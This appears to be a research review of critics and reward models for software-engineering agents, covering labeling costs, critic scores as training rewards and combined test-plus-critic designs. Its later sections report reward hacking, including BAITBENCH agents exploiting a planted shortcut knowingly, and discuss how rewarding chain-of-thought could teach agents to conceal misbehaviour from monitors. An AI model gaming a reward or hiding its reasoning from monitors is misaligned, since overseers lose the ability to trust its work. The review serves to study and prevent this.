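Detecting a small difference between two versions takes many labels. For two versions that differ on a quarter of the issues and by 5 points overall, Li calculates that detecting the gap with 80% probability takes 217 labeled pairs from a pool of 300 issues, or 202 with a judge whose verdicts correlate at 0.46 with the labels. Showing that the gap would hold on future issues takes about 778 pairs, or 613 with the judge. Half of the 20 version pairs differed by less than 5 points.

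On a benchmark with hidden tests, labeling a patch takes only a test run, and a team that can run the tests on every patch hardly needs a judge to compare versions. The method matters more where each label takes an engineer's time. Measuring false acceptance there also takes more labels as the agent gets stronger, because fewer of its patches are wrong. With 50 wrong patches, a false acceptance rate of 40% has a margin of error of about ±14 points. If an agent gets three quarters of its patches right, someone has to check about 200 patches to find 50 wrong ones.

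An audit corrects an average, such as a solve rate or the gain between two versions. A team can use it to judge how far to trust the critic's approvals, but it doesn't change how the critic ranks ten attempts at one issue. Changing that ranking requires retraining the critic on labeled attempts from the current agent, which takes far more data than an audit. Pan and colleagues sampled six attempts at each of their 2,438 tasks, about 14,600 in all, to get roughly 870 successes from their own agent. Better agents need fewer attempts, since one that solves half its tasks would produce 870 successes and as many failures in about 1,740 attempts.

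## What happens when the critic's score becomes a training reward?

A team that occasionally replaces its agent can label a new sample of patches each time. During reinforcement learning, however, the agent changes with every update, and if a critic supplies the reward, its scores influence those changes.

When a critic only chooses among attempts, only the highest-scoring attempt matters, and the agent doesn't change. A wrong patch that ranks fifth out of sixteen does no harm. In training, all sixteen scores are used to update the agent, which then produces the next attempts. Suppose the critic overrates attempts that end with a script printing a success message. Those attempts get higher rewards, so the agent produces more of them, and an error that once affected one attempt in fifty may come to affect most of them. The critic may also become less accurate as the agent improves, since Li's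 judges accepted more failed patches from stronger agents.

### How scores move the agent

Shum and colleagues sampled 16 attempts at each issue in their training runs and turned each attempt's reward into an advantage, which compares it with the other attempts at the same issue:

advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / group's standard deviation

The update makes the model more likely to repeat what it wrote in attempts with a positive advantage and less likely to repeat what it wrote in the others. It applies only to the agent's thoughts and actions, not to command outputs, which the model didn't write.

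In the invented example below, an agent makes four attempts at one issue. The last three columns give each attempt's advantage when the reward is the critic's score, the test result (1 or 0), or the sum of the two.

| Attempt | Hidden tests | Critic's score | Critic alone | Tests alone | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | pass | 0.95 | +1.44 | +1.00 | +1.37 |
| Q | pass | 0.40 | −0.83 | +1.00 | +0.48 |
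| R | fail | 0.70 | +0.41 | −1.00 | −0.65 |
| S | fail | 0.35 | −1.03 | −1.00 | −1.21 |

A system that submits the attempt with the highest critic score submits P, which is correct. Used as a training reward, the same scores discourage Q, which is also correct, and encourage R, which is wrong. Adding the test result makes the reward positive for every correct attempt and negative for every wrong one, while still rewarding P more than Q.

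When all four attempts at an issue fail, tests alone give them the same reward, so no attempt is above average and the agent learns nothing from the issue. A critic still gives them different scores. If these are 0.10, 0.12, 0.11 and 0.15, the standard deviation is so small that the last attempt gets an advantage of +1.60. That is a stronger push than P received, although the critic rated P almost certainly right and this attempt probably wrong. If the scores reflect which failure came closest, the agent learns something it couldn't learn from the tests, but if the small lead comes from a quirk of wording, the agent learns the quirk just as quickly.

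### Two critics that choose equally well

Shum and colleagues found that success at choosing doesn't guarantee success in training when they compared two early critics, A and B.

| | Critic A | Critic B |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Successes to failures | 2:1 | 1:4 |
| Source of attempts | Several agents | Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Source of tasks | Several collections | SWE-rebench |
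| Gain from choosing among attempts | +4.7% | +4.5% |
| Result as a training reward | Smooth improvement | Instability, then collapse |

A's AUC was 0.095 higher than B's, and its calibration error was about a third as large. On eight randomly chosen issues with 32 attempts each, A scored correct attempts high and incorrect ones low, so a threshold could separate them. B often scored correct attempts too low and incorrect ones too high, so their scores overlapped.

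The comparison is good evidence that the gain from choosing with a critic does not predict how well that critic will work as a reward. It can't show which of B's faults caused the collapse, because A and B differed in AUC, calibration and three ingredients of their training data. Shum and colleagues also don't say whether the reward in these two runs included test results.

They add a theoretical analysis that compares the update from a critic's scores with an ideal update, in which a right attempt earns 1 and a wrong one 0. Each of their three measures corresponds to a way the two can differ. Best@k is the probability that the highest-scoring attempt in a group is correct. The rest of the time, the largest reward goes to a wrong attempt. AUC covers the rest of the ranking. When a right attempt is paired with a wrong one, the wrong one earns more in a share of 1 − AUC of pairs, or about 22%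 for SWE-RM on Flash's attempts, where the AUC is 0.783. Poor calibration distorts the size of the rewards, such as when attempts that score 0.9 are right only 60% of the time.

Shum and colleagues' analysis treats the raw score as the reward. They write that it extends simply to training with advantages, but some of the errors it describes disappear there. For example, halving every score makes calibration worse but leaves every advantage unchanged, because the average and standard deviation used to compute the advantage halve too. AUC also counts pairs of attempts at different issues, even though each advantage is computed only from attempts at the same issue.

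The argument that a perfectly calibrated critic produces the ideal update on average also has a gap. If an agent solves half its issues, a critic that scores every attempt 0.5 is perfectly calibrated but gives the agent nothing to learn from. Training with advantages depends on whether the critic ranks and spaces attempts at the same issue sensibly. AUC and calibration error, as researchers usually compute them, measure this only indirectly.

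### Tests, critic or both

For their main training runs, Shum and colleagues used the finished SWE-RM critic. The agent started from Qwen3-30B-A3B, the same base model as the critic, after fine-tuning on the team's own collection of trajectories. It practised on tasks from SWE-Gym and SWE-rebench that were neither very easy nor very hard, with up to 100 steps per attempt. The team compared four rewards:

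- the results of the hidden fail-to-pass tests alone
- SWE-RM's score alone
- the score of a weaker critic alone, one trained on 5,000 examples instead of about 100,000, which chose about as well but had a lower AUC and worse calibration
- the tests and SWE-RM together

The combined reward, with *s* for the critic's score, is

1 + *s* if the patch resolves the issue,

*s* if it does not,

*s* − 0.5 if the agent never finishes.

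A passing patch gets a reward between 1 and 2 and a failing one between 0 and 1, so the critic can't raise a failing patch's reward above a passing one's. This is close to Jain and colleagues' hybrid score without the gate, but it uses hidden tests instead of generated ones.

On SWE-bench Verified, with one attempt per task, the agent trained on both tests and the SWE-RM critic solved 54.8% of tasks, compared with 51.8% for the agent trained on tests alone. Training on the critic alone did not produce this 3-point gain. That agent learned faster at first but ended up weaker, which Shum and colleagues attribute to errors in scores that no test had checked.

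They also tested the four agents on newer issues (SWE-bench Live), on other programming languages (SWE-bench Multilingual and Multi-SWE-bench Mini) and on command-line tasks (Terminal Bench). The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

| Reward in training | SWE-bench Live (Lite) | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench Mini | Terminal Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and SWE-RM | 22.4 | 35.7 | 20.0 | 32.5 |
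| SWE-RM alone | 20.4 | 33.0 | 18.8 | 31.3 |
| Tests alone | 20.0 | 33.3 | 18.5 | 30.0 |
| Weaker critic alone | 12.0 | 21.0 | 10.0 | 15.0 |

The combined reward beats tests alone by 1.5 to 2.5 points on all four. These results support the 3-point gain but aren't independent of it, because they come from the same trained agents. On SWE-bench Verified, 3 points is 15 tasks, and a second training run might give a somewhat different gap.

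Part of the gain may not come from the critic's judgement. The combined reward subtracts half a point when the agent never finishes, while Shum and colleagues describe the tests-only reward as 0 or 1. An agent that learned from this penalty to submit something before running out of steps would solve a few more tasks.

Adding a good critic raised scores by at most 2.5 points on these four benchmarks, while relying on the weaker one lowered them by 8 to 15 points compared with tests alone and halved the score on Terminal Bench. The team could not have predicted this drop from how well the weaker critic chose among attempts.

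A critic may replace tests more successfully if it has more information, such as the known correct fix that Zeng and colleagues' critic receives.

### Adding a rubric score to the test result

In April 2026, a team at the phone maker vivo published another combined reward. Han, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-TRACE*, replaced the single verdict with a rubric for each issue. (The group is not the one behind LatentSift, whose first author is also called Han.)

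One model reads the issue, the code and the tests and writes the rubric. The criteria cover which files or functions the agent should change, what kind of change to make, whether it works in an orderly way, and whether it stays within a reasonable number of steps. For the `kernS` crash, a rubric might require the agent to edit that function, give the missing variable a value on every path, and avoid repeating the same failing check. A critic then marks the finished trajectory on each criterion, and the weighted marks add up to a score between 0 and 1.

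The critic learned from pairs of trajectories. In some, one attempt had passed the tests and the other had failed. In others, both were plausible, and MiniMax 2.5, a general language model, preferred one after consulting the rubric. The penalty in training depends only on how far the better trajectory outscores the worse one:

penalty = −log σ(score of better − score of worse),

where σ is a function that turns any difference into a number between 0 and 1. This teaches the critic to order attempts at the same issue, and nothing in it makes a score of 0.7 mean a 70% chance of success.

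The reward combines this score, *s*, with the test result:

(1 − γ) × *s* if the patch fails,

γ + (1 − γ) × *s* if it passes,

with γ between 0.5 and 1. With γ = 0.7, for example, failing patches earn at most 0.3 and passing ones at least 0.7. With γ = 0.5 the gap closes, and the reward is exactly half of SWE-RM's, apart from the deduction for unfinished attempts. Since halving all rewards doesn't change the advantages, the two designs differ mainly in how much room they leave between the worst success and the best failure.

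Although the paper calls its critic a process reward model, the critic gives one score to the whole trajectory, so a useful search and a pointless one in the same attempt receive the same credit. The table shows the percentage of SWE-bench Verified tasks that agents with 4 and 30 billion parameters solved before reinforcement learning and after training with each reward.

| Agent | Before | Tests alone | Tests and rubric score |
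|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 37.8 | 36.2 | 38.9 |
| 30 billion | 59.2 | 61.1 | 63.5 |

Compared with training on tests alone, adding the rubric score gains 2.7 points for the small agent and 2.4 for the large one, about the same as SWE-RM's gain. The small agent got worse when it trained on tests alone, so more than half of its 2.7 points come from avoiding that decline. With the rubric score, it ended only 1.1 points above where it started.

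The agents trained with rubrics also used about 10% fewer tokens per issue. The rubric rewards short, orderly attempts, which makes the reduction weaker evidence of better work. But it shows that training moved the agents toward the behaviour the critic scores highly without lowering their success rate.

Two features of the design make it hard to attribute the whole gain to the critic's assessment of quality. The rubric writer has access to the tests, and some of the critic's training pairs are labeled with test results, so the score may partly duplicate the test results. The critic's output also helps determine which earlier steps a long-running agent keeps in memory. If the agents trained on tests alone lacked that memory, it may account for some of the gain.

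Han, Xie and colleagues then used the same critic to guide the trained agent as it worked. At each step the agent proposed several actions, the critic scored the attempt as it would look after each one, and the agent carried out the best. The large agent's success rate rose from 63.5% to 71.2%, and each issue took 36.5 minutes. When the agent instead ran complete attempts in parallel and chose among them, it reached 69.9% and took 63.8 minutes per issue. The small agent gained only 1.8 points from the step-by-step guidance. If training had taught the large agent to get high scores from the critic without solving issues, the critic's scores would probably have helped it much less.

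### Credit for single steps without a critic

A long attempt may contain one decisive edit among fifty routine steps, and a single reward for the whole attempt can't single it out. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, estimate the value of individual steps by running alternatives. (Li alone is the author of the study of prompted judges.)

The method needs software environments that a program can save at any point and restore later. After the agent finishes an attempt, the method picks up to four of its steps. It prefers steps where the model was unsure what to do, and gives more weight to edits and shell commands than to reading files. For each one, it restores the project to its state just before the step, has the agent take a different action and continue to the end, and runs the hidden tests on the result. The step's advantage is

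result of the real attempt − result of the alternative,

where each result is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Suppose an agent edits `kernS` and eventually passes. If the alternative fails, the edit gets +1. If the alternative passes too, the edit gets 0, since it made no difference. If the real attempt fails and the alternative passes, the edit gets −1. The remaining steps receive the usual comparison with the average of the group, which here consists of eight attempts at the issue.

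A single alternative gives a noisy estimate, because much later events can determine whether either run succeeds. If restoring the project works perfectly, averaging over many alternatives gives the true difference in the chance of success between the action taken and others the agent might have chosen at that step. However, the method picks its steps after seeing the whole attempt, so training gives extra weight to the kinds of step it tends to pick.

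Li, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B separately with several rewards and repeated each run three times. They also built their own version of SWE-TRACE's rubric reward. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

| Training | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Live | SWE-rebench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests alone | 36.4 | 31.1 | 27.9 |
| Tests and rubric score | 39.1 | 33.7 | 30.2 |
| Counterfactual replay | 41.7 | 35.9 | 32.6 |
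| Counterfactual replay and rubric score | 44.9 | 38.8 | 35.4 |

The standard deviation of SWE-bench Verified scores across repeated runs was at most 0.8 points, so chance is unlikely to explain these gaps. The rubric reward's gain of 2.7 points, measured by a different team, also confirms that adding a critic to test results raises scores by two to three points.

Adding rubrics to training on tests gained 2.7 points, adding replay gained 5.3, and adding both gained 8.5, close to the sum of the separate gains. The rubric score therefore probably contributes something besides the step-level credit missing from test results, such as a preference among attempts that all pass. Replay already supplies step-level credit, so a critic that supplied only that would have added little to replay.

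Replay uses more computing. For 24,000 training attempts each, training on tests took 188 hours of processor time on Nvidia's H100 chips, training with rubrics took 233, and replay took 321. To check whether the extra computing alone explained replay's gain, Li, Wang and colleagues let the tests-only run continue for as long as replay had taken. It completed 37,824 attempts, but the extra training raised its score by only 0.3 points, to 36.7%, compared with 41.7% for replay.

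A control version tested whether the gain came from finding better attempts to learn from. It ran the same alternatives, but when one succeeded where the real attempt had failed, it trained on the successful one. With 48 hours of processor time per run, this version solved 34.4% of tasks, compared with 33.3% for tests alone and 36.2% for replay. Comparing the real step with its alternative evidently teaches the agent more than swapping in the better attempt.

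Replay's advantage over tests alone depends on being able to copy the environment using few resources. In a smaller experiment, replay solved 34.8% of tasks when the researchers counted saving, restoring and rerunning at twice their actual resource use, and 33.2% when they counted them at four times, compared with 33.4% for tests alone.

Replay also depends entirely on the tests. If a wrong patch passes, the steps that led to it receive the same credit as steps that led to a real fix. The paper calls for a trustworthy final check, and recommends strengthening the tests and confirming results with a critic such as SWE-RM.

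### Counting the critic only after the tests pass

Both combined rewards described above rank passing attempts first, but the critic still ranks the failures. When no attempt solves an issue, the critic's score is the whole reward. The example with four failed attempts shows that a small difference in that score can then strongly affect the agent's training.

A stricter design counts the critic's score only when the program is correct. *ReCode* (2025), which Masud and colleagues discuss as Posterior-GRPO, uses this rule to train a model that reasons before it writes a program. A separate model scores the reasoning from 0 to 1. The stated purpose of the rule is to prevent reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn reward without doing the task. Adding a learned score carelessly to the reward can lead the model to raise that score at the expense of correct code. Under this rule, a wrong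 program gains nothing from reasoning that reads well, but the critic can still rank the correct programs.

The designs differ in what sets the advantages within a group of attempts at one issue.

| Reward | All attempts fail | Some pass | All pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests alone | No push | Tests | No push |
| Critic alone | Critic | Critic | Critic |
| Tests plus critic's score (SWE-RM, SWE-TRACE) | Critic | Tests, then critic | Critic |
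| Critic counts only after a pass (ReCode) | No push from the critic | Tests, then critic among passing attempts | Critic |

The gate prevents the agent from learning from its better failures. For an agent that fails most of its training issues, this learning may be a large part of the critic's benefit. For a strong agent, many groups consist mostly of successes, and the gate keeps the critic's ranking of those. No experiment has compared the gate and the sum on the same coding agent, so it is unknown how much each kind of group contributes to the three-point gains.

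A gate also avoids the danger that Masud and colleagues see in weighted sums, where a high critic score can make up for failed tests. Suppose the tests have a weight of 0.3 and the critic 0.7. A failing patch that the critic scores at 0.9 earns 0.63, while a passing one scored at 0.3 earns 0.51, so training favours the failing patch. SWE-TRACE's reward is also a weighted sum, but it requires γ to exceed 0.5, which gives the tests more than half the weight, so a failing patch can't outscore a passing one. The objection therefore applies more to the choice of weights than to adding the scores.

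The critic can override the tests in more cases when the test signal is graded. If the reward counts the share of tests passed, a patch that passes nine of ten can lose to one that passes seven but has a higher critic score, even with most of the weight on the tests. The safe weight for the critic then depends on how small the differences in test scores can be.

Masud and colleagues also propose that research teams report several checks, including how closely the critic's ranking agrees with the test results and whether reward and accuracy diverge during training. If the average critic score keeps rising while the share of solved tasks stays flat, the agent is probably learning to satisfy the critic. They ask teams to remove each part of the reward in turn and measure the effect on the final task, since a change in total reward may not reflect a change in task performance.

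A team can detect this divergence only if it measures success with something other than the reward. *BoT-GRPO* (2026) trains small models to write single-page web applications from users' requests. The reward combines compiler messages, linter warnings and the opinions of judges based on Claude Sonnet 4.5. When one of these sources objects to a particular line, the penalty is strongest at that line and fades with distance, so the model gets feedback on specific parts of its output. The final evaluation used Claude Opus 4.6 instead of Sonnet 4.5. Another judge compared screenshots of two finished pages without seeing the code or any reward.

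A judge that sees only the finished page can't be influenced by tidy code or confident comments. Switching from Sonnet to Opus is a weaker safeguard, because two models from one developer may share the preferences that the agent has learned to satisfy. For a coding agent, hidden tests that aren't part of the reward would be a better safeguard.

### When the critic reads the agent's thoughts

SWE-RM's critic scores the whole interaction, including what the agent writes between commands. When such a critic only chooses among attempts, a confident tone can at worst make it score one patch too high. In training, the updates directly change how the agent writes that text. Writing "the fix works" is much easier than making the fix work, so if the sentence raises the score even slightly, the agent can earn reward without fixing the bug.

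It is still unclear how much trained critics rely on such sentences, but hiding the agent's thoughts from Jain and colleagues' critic lowered its performance by only 1.4 points when it chose among attempts. That is a small loss to accept when the critic's score is a training reward, because the agent can adapt to the critic.

ReCode's gate does not remove this risk. It prevents the model from trading correct code for a higher reasoning score, but among correct programs, the reasoning score still determines which attempts the model learns from. The reward therefore shapes the model's reasoning even if that reasoning doesn't explain how the model reached its answer.

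This matters beyond the quality of patches, because developers also read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting, to detect misbehaviour. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) shows how informative that reasoning can be. Its seven agents did data-analysis tasks with a planted shortcut that raised the visible score but failed on hidden data. The agents took the shortcut in 57.1% of runs, and a prompt telling them not to lowered the rate by only 6.2 percentage points. In most of the runs where they cheated, six of the seven agents showed that they knew, for instance by naming the shortcut. The experiment had no critic giving rewards, and its tasks weren't repairs to existing software, but it shows that current agents often exploit a flawed score and that what they write often reveals it.

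A reward that depends on the agent's written reasoning could remove the evidence of bad behaviour and leave the behaviour. If a critic marks down an attempt because the agent wrote that it would special-case the test, the agent can get a higher reward by fixing the code properly or by no longer writing the sentence, and the second is easier to learn. OpenAI therefore avoids penalising misaligned reasoning during reinforcement learning, according to its May 2026 *Accidental CoT Grading Analysis* (CoT means chain of thought).

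In the same announcement, OpenAI disclosed that the separation had failed in places. Some graders, language models that score transcripts for the reward, had accidentally seen the chain of thought, and this affected models that OpenAI had released. The company fixed those parts of the reward and found no clear evidence that the reasoning had become less useful for monitoring. *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis.

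OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reaches a similar conclusion about reinforcement learning in general. It finds that training at current scales doesn't appear to meaningfully reduce monitorability, meaning how well a monitor can predict properties of an agent's behaviour, such as deception.

These findings are reassuring about a limited leak of the agent's reasoning into training that was meant to exclude it. They don't cover a reward like SWE-RM's, where the critic reads the agent's messages in every attempt by design. Shum and colleagues measured how that reward affected the agent's success rate, but did not examine whether its written reasoning still honestly reflected its actions.
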